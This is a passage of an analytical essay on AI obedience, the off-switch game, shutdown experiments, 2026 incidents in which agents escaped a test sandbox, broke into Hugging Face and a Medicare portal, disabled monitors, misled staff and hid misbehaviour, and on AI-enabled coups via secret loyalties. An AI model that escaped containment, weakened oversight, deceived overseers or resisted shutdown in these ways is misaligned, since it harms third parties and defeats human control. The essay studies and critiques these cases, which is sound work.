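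These are informal exchanges under a blog post, and Kulveit admits his central prediction is uncertain. He wants a theory of how bargains turn out between agents of unequal ability, and says a lack of money forced his group to cut its experiments on this to almost nothing. Even a weaker agent might get a good deal if its client has plenty of other hotels to choose from.

Kulveit suggests an institution like a state that works to empower its citizens. Consumer law already does this on a small scale, by giving people rights that don't depend on how well they bargain. Under the EU proposal, a consumer wouldn't lose those rights by using an agent, even a fully autonomous one. If the law entitles guests next to a building site to €900, the nurse doesn't need to out-argue the chain's agent. But she needs an authority willing to enforce the law, and lawmakers who still have a reason to listen to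 people like her when the chain asks them to change it.

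## Rules the AI itself must follow: the off-switch game and the breaches of 2026

A hotel chain obeys consumer law because its managers can read the law and a court can make the company pay. An AI agent has no money to lose, and it follows an instruction such as "stay inside the test environment" only to the extent that its training makes it do so. A decade ago, in "The Off-Switch Game", four researchers worked out when an AI system would have a reason to let people stop it. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and other companies crossed limits their developers had set. In one case, the developer didn't notice for almost eight weeks.

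### How a written rule becomes behaviour

A developer can put a rule in the instructions a language model receives and train the model by rewarding answers that comply, but it can't enact the rule inside the model the way a parliament enacts a speed limit by voting for it. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model to make compliant answers more likely. An inspector won't find the rule written among those numbers, and the model may have learned something that earned the same rewards but differs from the rule's intended meaning.

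Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a harmless-looking incident, one of six that OpenAI published in September 2026. Someone asked an unreleased model for the names of all lakes above a certain size. The model found the right answer but also had to cite a web source, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. This met the requirement but defeated its purpose, which was to let the reader check the answer against an independent source.

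A worse misreading followed in October, when OpenAI agents twice weakened the company's monitoring, according to The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. One agent switched off automatic alerts to staff. A few days later, another removed a monitor and told staff the opposite. OpenAI said that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took standard coding instructions as permission to weaken them. A human employee who understood what the safeguards were for would not have read the instructions that way.

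OpenAI could add a rule against removing monitors. But an agent would still have to recognise a monitor and decide which instruction takes priority when two conflict. It would rely on the same training that failed before to do both.

### The off-switch game

No list of rules covers every case, so people need to be able to stop an AI system when the rules fail. But a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being stopped. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when a system would leave its off switch alone.

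The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to produce value for the human, but it is unsure how much she values the action. If that value is *U*, acting yields *U*, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields *U* if she allows the action and 0 if she doesn't.

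Suppose the nurse's shopping agent has found a non-refundable hotel. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would like the hotel, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −20. The expected values are:

- book at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2;
- switch off: 0;
- ask her, if she judges perfectly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Asking is best because she blocks the booking exactly when it would harm her. The agent doesn't need a built-in rule to obey her, since her veto gives it information that is useful for its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is rational, asking is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

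Real people make mistakes, but even if the nurse errs 10% of the time in each direction, asking her is still the best option, yielding 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6. The agent would do better by switching itself off only if she were wrong more than about 43% of the time.

The agent's own confidence has a larger effect:

| Agent's confidence that she would like the hotel | Book at once | Ask a perfect judge | Ask a judge who errs 10% of the time |
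|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

An agent that is certain of +10 gets 10 by booking and only 9 by asking, so it has no reason to defer to her. In this example, the agent loses its reason to defer at about 95% confidence, and it then bypasses her whether or not that confidence is justified.

The agent has more reason to ask when the stakes are higher. If a bad hotel cost her 2,000 instead of 20, the agent would have to be more than 99.94% sure before it stopped asking. The game is therefore more reassuring about catastrophes than about ordinary decisions, provided that the agent recognises a possible catastrophe.

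Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that it can be wrong for a machine to defer to people. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car knows what it has to do and the child doesn't. As AI systems improve, adults may end up in the toddler's position. A system has less reason to let people stop it when it knows more about what they want and sees them make more mistakes than it does. Designers could keep the system less certain about what people want than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

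### When a helpful AI has reason not to ask

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

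| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average result would be −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that code's worst outcome is −1, and asks only about the newer code, which can crash her computer. A perfectly helpful assistant with a perfectly rational user therefore acts without asking her half the time.

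If the assistant could tell her everything it knows, she could safely make every decision. The effect of telling her only part of it is less predictable. Garber and colleagues show that better information never lowers the best result the two can achieve together, but it can make the assistant defer less often. A regulator who required AI systems to tell their overseers more could therefore expect better outcomes, but not necessarily more obedience.

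The original game also assumes that asking has no downside, and its main result depends on that. An agent that is 95% sure gains only 1 by asking a perfect judge, so if an interruption lowers the nurse's payoff by more than 1, she is better off if it doesn't ask. Programmers who click through hundreds of approval prompts bear the burden of such interruptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other information an AI can get, as well as on how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

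Another approach is to make deference a value in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines a small set of values which guarantee that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off, even in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework of this kind as *lexicographic*, meaning that the values are strictly ranked and no gain on a lower one makes up for a loss on a higher one. The agent then defers even when it is certain. But the proof applies only to agents that already have these values, and developers still have to train them in.

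The off-switch game has the same gap, because it assumes a robot whose only goal is the human's good. If training has instead taught an agent to pursue a high test score, a person who stops it is an obstacle to that goal, and uncertainty about what she wants gives the agent no reason to ask her.

### Experiments on shutdown

Language models sometimes avoid being switched off in experiments. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines what he considers the most comprehensive study, in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

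Clearer instructions removed most of this resistance. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

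Thorstad concludes that the study is weak evidence for the fear that AI would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake, the models had conflicting instructions, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. This is a fair assessment of the models' motives, but it is less reassuring about rules. The researchers got the models to comply by finding the ambiguity and rewording the instruction, whereas a developer may learn of an ambiguity only after an agent has acted on it.

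Thorstad also criticises attempts to train away an agent's motive to stay on. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between short and long runs, so that they had nothing to gain by staying on. Thorstad objects that such agents also pass up useful work that takes longer, which he counts as a "safety tax". Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often agents cross limits in practice, and by the second half of 2026 there was more evidence on this than a maths test could provide.

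### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability left the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Hugging Face had already detected and announced an intrusion but only learned the following week whose agents were responsible. Earlier warning signs included unexpected communication between OpenAI's agents, which the company's report first records in May.

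The other cases came to light more slowly. An OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal and opened some non-public files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that, according to the Australian authorities, the agent had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says that the company knew about the edits for weeks but chose not to disclose them because they resembled behaviour it had already described. In September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its network access.

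| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | From mid-May | OpenAI and, separately, outside researchers | After the researchers had published their findings |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, on 11 August | To the Australian government on 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19 July | To Hugging Face on 20 July, publicly on 21 July |
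| Outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring, after about 15 minutes | Late September |

The Hugging Face dates for OpenAI come from Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

Chin and colleagues argue that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. In the Medicare case, sensing failed for 54 days. In September, sensing worked quickly, and a human reviewer began looking at the alert three minutes after it appeared, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The company also found earlier cases whose seriousness its monitoring had underrated. In some, the alert system treated an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as evidence that the agent hadn't reached the outside service.

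Anthropic and other firms besides OpenAI have also disclosed agents that went beyond their instructions, according to AP's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In October, Anthropic's models tried to access government sites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports.

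### Pauses and a faster off switch

OpenAI halted training twice in three months, the first time after the Hugging Face breach. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Meanwhile, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for the whole industry to slow down.

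OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI was offering at least one model numbered 6.2 by early December. The company lost some time to these interruptions, and it alone decided when they should end.

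A more lasting change was Control Room, a central off switch described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces an answer. Once someone stops a task, permission ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, models that depend on it cannot run until it recovers.

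Unlike the switch in the off-switch game, this one doesn't depend on the model's willingness to defer. Its weak point is the decision to use it, because the 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene. In September, reaching and carrying out that decision took hours. OpenAI has addressed this by letting another AI model, which monitors the training, order a stop itself. But the switch then depends on OpenAI's monitoring, which agents weakened twice in October.

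### Official inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so it was not a response to the breach. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their security incidents and safeguards, along with some of their marketing. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that when the FTC confirmed the investigation, it did not say whether it had found any violations.

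Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging violations of consumer protection law. California followed in November. Its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that figure. Consumer protection law may also be a poor fit, since it largely governs how companies treat their customers, and Hugging Face and the Australian government were not harmed as customers of OpenAI.

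Officials elsewhere have less access. A British parliamentary committee cited the July breach as an example of AI systems overriding instructions. But Britain's AI Security Institute can't demand access to a model before or after its release, as Mondaq notes in a summary of the committee's report, so the institute has to rely on what companies agree to show it.

### Disobedience and the intent to dominate

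The breaches show that strict limits did not reliably hold, even though the company that set them had strong reasons to enforce them. They don't show how often agents obey, because calculating a failure rate from the 80 incidents requires knowing how many runs stayed within their limits. The number of incidents found also depends on the search, since a company that checks its records more carefully will find more of them.

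Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, disputes that the agents in the Hugging Face case went rogue. He told the Associated Press that people had chosen to switch off some safeguards and that the system followed its prompt. He is right that people made that choice, and OpenAI's report says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. But OpenAI had not switched off the isolation, and it says nobody meant the agents to attack another company.

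An agent that intended to dominate would probably keep its access, or seek more, after its task no longer required it. The reported aims were much narrower. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, the one in the Medicare portal was looking for spending figures, and the one in September was trying to identify who wrote a blog post. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the factors that help explain the July breach. In the off-switch game, a robot that gives up scores 0, which is better than its score for doing harm. If training never rewards an agent for giving up, the agent lacks that option, and crossing a limit may be the only way left to score.

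Some incidents are harder to explain as single-mindedness. The agent that removed a monitor in October also misled staff about it. During the training of GPT-5.6, several instances of the model wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from users. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes another incident that involved removing an "obligation to be subservient". One would expect concealment from an agent with ambitions of its own, but also from one whose training rewarded work that looked successful, and the incidents alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

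Domination, in Pettit's sense, requires unchecked power but not bad intent. OpenAI lost control of particular agents, but it could still stop the run, withdraw the model and disconnect the rest. Chin and colleagues likewise note that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. The Australian government, by contrast, had no say over the agent that entered its portal, and it heard about the intrusion 84 days later, when OpenAI chose to tell it.

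Better evidence about intent may come from Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that OpenAI admitted in November to assess its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first three claims depend heavily on the last, because a model that can hide its reasoning could pass every test and leave no trace in the logs.

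## Rules enforced by machines, and the power of those who write them

If developers learn to make AI systems obey, governments and companies could use those systems to enforce rules on people. For example, cars could be unable to exceed the speed limit, and software could pay a tenant's rent even if the tenant wants to withhold it. People would lose the ability to disobey, and whoever wrote the rules would gain power over everyone the machines controlled.

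### Law and technological management

Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, contrasts two ways of regulating people. The first is law, in which authorities publish a standard, threaten a penalty for breaking it and sometimes impose that penalty. This works only on people who can understand a rule, think about it and adjust what they do, so it would be pointless to order trees to drop their leaves on 14 October. This is also why laws have to be public, reasonably clear and possible to obey.

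*Technological management*, a term from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, means designing products, places or processes so that people can't do the unwanted thing or aren't involved at all. Fences and safes are old examples, but networked AI could extend the method to much more of life. For example, instead of fining drivers who exceed a speed limit, a regulator could have cars built that can't exceed it. Drivers then wouldn't need to know the limit or decide whether to obey it.

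Lucy defends a "thin" account of agency, in which an agent is aware of the world, engages with it through thought and action, and has some control over how she does so. He distinguishes agency from autonomy, which for him means stepping back from one's desires and deciding which to act on. Someone who acts on every impulse can therefore be an agent without being autonomous.

Lucy explores what technological management would do to agency by imagining that machines replace much of private law. Software carries out contracts automatically, and virtual boundaries called geofences keep people off one another's land. Infallible cars and AI surgeons end negligence claims, and a tamper-proof register determines who owns what. If everything else stayed the same, it seems obvious that people would have less agency, since nobody would decide whether to keep a contract or how carefully to drive. They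 might also lose the chance to argue. If the register wrongly gave a widow's garden to her neighbour, the geofence would lock her out, and she could contest the error only if the designers had provided a way.

Lucy considers three objections. The first is that people freed from dull decisions could make more fulfilling ones instead. He replies that nothing guarantees this, and that the companies building the technology have so far shown little respect for their users' agency. That is a reason to distrust those companies, but it doesn't show that the exchange would be bad, and many people would gladly give up tasks like reading a lease.

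The second objection is that machines would gain the agency people lost, so the total would stay the same. Lucy accepts that machines can be agents in his thin sense, which covers even a program that turns on the heating when the temperature drops. But he argues that the transfer would still be a loss, because tools matter only for their usefulness, while people matter in themselves.

Finally, Lucy answers the possible objection that agency can't be counted with a measure of freedom from the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter. If *F* is the number of actions a person is free to perform and *U* the number that other people prevent, her overall freedom is *F* / (*F* + *U*). In an example adapted from Carter, one person can walk down a street, take a neighbour's orange juice and walk away. A geofence stops a second person from taking the juice. The first scores 3/3 and the second 2/3.

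The measure counts stealing juice the same as taking a walk. Lucy admits that the lost options are mostly chances to do "bad stuff", and that people should regret losing them only if agency is valuable even when used badly. He concludes that the change would reduce human agency, though he doesn't claim it is certain to happen.

Counting options supports his argument less clearly than he suggests, because he mostly leaves out potential victims. A car that can't speed takes one option from its driver, but a pedestrian it would otherwise have killed keeps all of hers, so the total number of options could rise. A better reason to keep disobedience possible is that rules are sometimes unjust or don't account for an emergency. Someone who can break a rule can act first and explain herself to a court later. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, her arrest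 set off a boycott of the city's segregated buses. Seats that locked automatically against black passengers would have made her refusal impossible, though people could still have boycotted the buses.

### Speed assistance in cars

Intelligent speed assistance, which compares a car's speed with the local limit, is a small-scale test of these ideas. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires it in new vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers choose between two designs. The first warns the driver, typically with a flashing light and then, if she stays slightly over the limit for six seconds, a sound or a vibrating pedal. The second cuts engine power until she presses the accelerator harder. A third design, not among these options, could cut the power without allowing her to override it.

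| | Warning | Limiter she can override | Limiter she can't override |
|---|---|---|---|
| She drifts over the limit | She gets a warning | The car slows down | The car slows down |
| She is rushing an injured child to hospital | She ignores the warning | She presses harder | She can't go faster |
| The car misreads a sign as 30 instead of 80 | She ignores the warning | She presses harder | She is stuck at 30 |
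| She wants to race a friend | She can, and risks a fine | She can, and risks a fine | She can't |
| EU rules on speed assistance | Permit it | Permit it | Forbid it |

EU law forbids the third design by requiring that speed assistance let drivers exceed the speed it prompts. Drivers must also be able to switch the system off, although it turns back on each time they start the car. The European Commission describes the driver as "always in full control" of the speed.

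The third row of the table shows a practical reason for this rule. To pass the approval test, a system has to identify the speed limit correctly for only 90% of the distance driven. If ordinary roads resembled the test, someone who drove 15,000 km a year in a car that barely passed would have the wrong limit for 1,500 km. The British consumer organisation Which? points out that cameras can pick up signs meant for a parallel road. Awan (2026) reports that Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles, found gaps in how the approval process measures performance on real roads.

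When drivers are left in control, some switch off speed assistance. A Which? survey of more than 1,500 drivers found that nearly half of those with the feature switched it off at least sometimes, according to GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'*. Most said they didn't need it. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that only 16% of more than 500 German lorry drivers said they turned it off. Neither figure shows how many of them then broke the limit. But in 2005, the researchers Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated that making it impossible for British vehicles to exceed the limit would prevent 37% of fatal accidents. If that is even roughly right, an unconditional right to override leads to many deaths that a stricter system would prevent.

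The limiter a driver can override is probably the best compromise of the three. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, calls systems that cut engine power the most effective and appreciated kind. This limiter also complicates Lucy's view that law and technological management differ in kind, because it physically slows the car but still leaves the decision to the driver. It comes back on every time the car starts, so the default favours the speed limit. A driver can also bind herself more tightly, as Andrea did with her keys, by choosing a setting that makes her push the pedal all the way down to override the limiter.

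Hard limits can be reasonable. EU law has long required fixed speed limiters in heavy lorries, generally set at 90 km/h. A single known limit for professional drivers is much easier to justify than one that changes whenever a camera reads a sign, because a misread sign can't alter it.

Constant surveillance could control drivers almost as tightly as a hard limiter. If a car reported every offence to the police, its driver could still speed but would face a penalty each time. The European Commission's requirements largely prevent this. They bar speed assistance systems from keeping or transmitting records of speeding, except where the system needs them to work or other vehicle-approval rules require them.

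### Two stories about a protective rule

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), the limiter nobody can override governs the whole of life. After a terrible war on his planet, an inventor named Sledge builds robots "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". The robots reach the town where Underhill sells ordinary household robots and, following their directive to the letter, forbid anything that might hurt people, including driving a car or handling a kitchen knife. They also count unhappiness as harm, so they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Sledge tries to destroy the machine that controls them and fails. They operate on him too, and afterward he is cheerful and remembers none of it. Underhill assures the robots that he is happy and sits with folded hands, because he has nothing left to do.

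In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant computers, the Machines, manage the world's economy, but people keep their jobs and can still disobey them. Small errors have appeared, such as a canal behind schedule and a surplus of steel. The world's leader suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring instructions. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works out that the Machines caused the errors deliberately, to remove those opponents from positions of influence. Asimov's robots may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, and the Machines apply this rule to humanity as a whole. They reason that humanity would suffer without them, so they protect themselves. Disobedience makes no difference because they allow for it in their calculations.

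Underhill has no real options left, so he fails the first test of agency. The Machines' opponents have options, but using them doesn't affect the outcome, so they fail the third. Both stories depend on the premise that preventing harm outranks what people choose, and that a machine decides what counts as harm. Strict obedience alone wouldn't produce either result. If Sledge had added to the robots' directive that an adult's refusal is final, they could have followed it just as strictly and still let Underhill cook dinner.

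Williamson also needs the premise that nobody can change the directive. Sledge put the controls beyond human reach because he feared that people would use his robots for war. He had a point, since rules that an owner can rewrite at will don't protect anyone from that owner.

Asimov also assumes that the Machines are right about what is good for humanity. Calvin welcomes their rule because it ends war and economic crisis. The story therefore raises the question of whether self-government is worth having even if people govern themselves badly, and readers can disagree with Calvin. Neither story is evidence of how real AI systems would behave. The companies' written principles for their models include many considerations, such as respect for users' choices, and don't put protection from harm above everything else.

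### Obedient AI in a few hands

Under strict licensing, a developer would need government permission to build the most capable AI. This would probably favour large firms that could afford the compliance work, and a government worried about security might approve only a few developers or run its own project. If the resulting AI systems never refused an order, the people in charge of them would have an enormous workforce that did whatever they wanted.

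Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They argue that seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who might refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. According to the report, advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

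1. *Open loyalty.* A head of state or military commander replaces human staff with AI systems that answer only to him.
2. *Secret loyalty.* The head of an AI company has its systems trained to serve him in secret. Military robots built on them pass their security tests, and later carry out a coup.
3. *Exclusive access.* A few insiders get sole use of AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, hacking or weapons design, and build up their power until nobody can stop them.

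A rule that AI must obey its operator makes the first route easier and does nothing about the third. Publishing the rules doesn't prevent the second, because the published version would leave out a secret loyalty. The third already exists on a small scale, since insiders at AI companies can use versions that outsiders can't, as OpenAI's staff did in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

All three routes require AI far more capable and reliable than current agents, and the first two also require governments to put it in charge of the use of force. No one has yet staged such a coup, so no one knows how likely one is. The argument applies even if AI has no ambitions of its own, and making AI more obedient doesn't refute it. A reader's comment on the report adds that someone attempting such a coup would have to rely on the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it.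 A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

Licensing may still be justified, because without it more people could acquire dangerous capabilities, and inspectors might have no right to check AI systems for secret loyalties. Licensing is dangerous when it concentrates control of AI without limiting what licence holders and the government may do with it.

### Whether built-in constraints coerce users

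Rule-writers can have power over ordinary users without a coup. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss a personal AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of its built-in values. If this is coercion, they argue, the coercer is whoever chose the constraint, and the AI is only the means. But a user who can easily buy meat herself, or through another assistant, isn't being coerced, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce customers who can shop elsewhere.

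Some researchers want the people affected to decide such constraints democratically, instead of leaving them to experts. Reasonable people disagree deeply about values, and nobody can prove who is right. A fair vote might give the constraints a political justification where a theoretical one is unavailable. For this argument to succeed, according to Steingrüber and Baum, its supporters have to establish four claims:

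- constraints built into AI can coerce its users;
- such coercion would be unjustified;
- a democratic procedure could justify it;
- leaving the decision to experts could not prevent the unjustified coercion.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all of them. The second claim assumes that coercion is wrong, which is awkward for people who start from uncertainty about values, although they may be surer of this than of most other moral claims. The third faces a regress, because a vote needs rules about who votes and how, and those rules need justification too. What everybody can agree on may also be too little to restrain a dangerous system. As for the fourth, experts could choose constraints by weighing rival moral theories by their plausibility, or regulators could ensure that several AI systems with different values are always available, so that users can switch. Steingrüber and Baum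 favour a mixture of expert judgement, public participation and safeguards against monopoly.

Strict licensing weakens the argument that users who dislike one assistant's rules can switch to another. If only three assistants are licensed and all follow the same official code, which forbids buying meat, a woman who wants hers to buy it can't switch to one that will. The code then works much like a statute and needs similar public authority.

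But variety among AI assistants is a poor safeguard when a constraint protects other people, because someone planning a coup needs only one permissive AI. Uniform rules therefore make sense for a short list of grave harms to others, with the rest left to competing assistants. People will disagree about where to draw that line, since an animal rights activist would say that buying meat also harms others. An elected legislature has a better claim than a company to settle the question, though a majority could still use AI to impose its tastes on a minority.

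### Limits on the rule-writers

Constitutions deal with concentrated power by dividing it, and developers and governments can do the same with AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers share their best systems with several institutions and that governments buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. They also want audits for secret loyalties. An army might buy drones from three companies, with auditors who answer to neither the companies nor the generals. This helps only if the suppliers are independent, because three products based on the same underlying model could all share one hidden loyalty.

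People also need a way to appeal, and sometimes it has to work immediately. A father driving to the hospital can't wait for a tribunal that meets next month, so he needs to be able to override his car's speed limiter by pressing the accelerator harder. When the possible harm is small or reversible, machines could let people override a rule first and answer for it later. A request for help building a biological weapon has to be reviewed first, because nobody can undo the result.

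Publishing the rules makes them easier to challenge, especially if officials also publish how often the machines misapply them. EU law partly does this for speed assistance by requiring manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance drivers travel with it switched off, and how often they override the limits it displays. National authorities pass the totals to the European Commission. A high override rate could reveal a bad rule or a bad camera, but if nobody could override the limiter, the figures would show perfect compliance even when the rule or camera was bad.

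An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule they might otherwise leave alone, though not necessarily to reconsider it carefully. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then renewed some of them repeatedly before letting them lapse in 2020. Expiry is also risky for rules that restrain the powerful. For example, a ban on using military AI against the country's own parliament could lapse because the parliament was too divided to renew it. It would be safer to put expiry dates on powers to control people and keep protections against those powers in force unless a large majority repeals them.

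Finally, developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, including orders to help with a coup, no matter who gives them. This would partly replace the check provided by soldiers who might have refused. One objection is that it gives machines a veto over elected governments. The veto is tolerable if the AI only stops work, because officials can still switch it off and do the job themselves. An AI that actively resisted leaders it judged illegitimate would be far more dangerous, because it might judge wrongly.

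A seizure of power can also look legal. In March 1933, after the authorities had arrested many Communist deputies, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An AI that checked only for a valid statute might have carried out the cabinet's orders. Developers could tell it to look for other signs, such as arrests of legislators or cancelled elections, but then whoever chose the signs would have considerable influence over which governments it served.

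The refusal also lasts only as long as nobody trains it away, so no single person should be able to approve changes to the model. Even with that safeguard, AI refusals would be more fragile than human ones. A general who orders his troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that some of them will refuse. But copies of one model have the same training, so someone who finds a way to make one of them comply has probably found a way to make them all comply. A state could reduce this risk by reserving some military and government posts for people, even where machines would do the work better.

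## Activities kept for people by rule: chess and Go

Chess and Go players have kept their competitions for people long after machines surpassed them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in 2016. The best chess programs now have ratings of around 3,600 on computer lists, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are only roughly comparable, but if they were equivalent, Carlsen at his best would score less than 2% of the points against such a program.

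People still play chess in huge numbers. Chess.com's *Fair Play Update* (2026) reports that the site, the largest for chess, closed 152,000 accounts in January 2026 for breaking its fair play rules, or 0.52% of its active users. That implies about 29 million active players that month.

### How officials keep engines out

FIDE (2024), the International Chess Federation, forbids the deliberate use of electronic devices or any other source of information or advice during a game. Players may study with engines before and after it. FIDE's *FPL Regulations 2024* (2024) treat an attempt to cheat as cheating. They also apply to trainers, relatives, journalists and spectators, any of whom could signal a move.

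Chess tournaments enforce their rules through security checks and software analysis of games. FIDE's *Fair Play Measures World Amateur 2025* (2025) ban even electronic cigarettes from the playing area and require security screening for spectators. The European Chess Union's *European Anti-cheating rules* add random checks during games. The sports site The Bridge reports that officials at the 2025 World Cup had a scanner that detects semiconductors even in a switched-off device. The officials also ran every game through software by the computer scientist Ken Regan, which estimates a player's strength from his moves and compares it with his rating.

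Nobody can search an online player, so Chess.com relies mostly on statistics to detect cheating. It was analysing about 20 million games a day in early 2025, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. The March *Fair Play Update* (2026) explains that a complaint from an opponent almost always triggers an automatic review. For prize events, the company has added monitoring software called Proctor.

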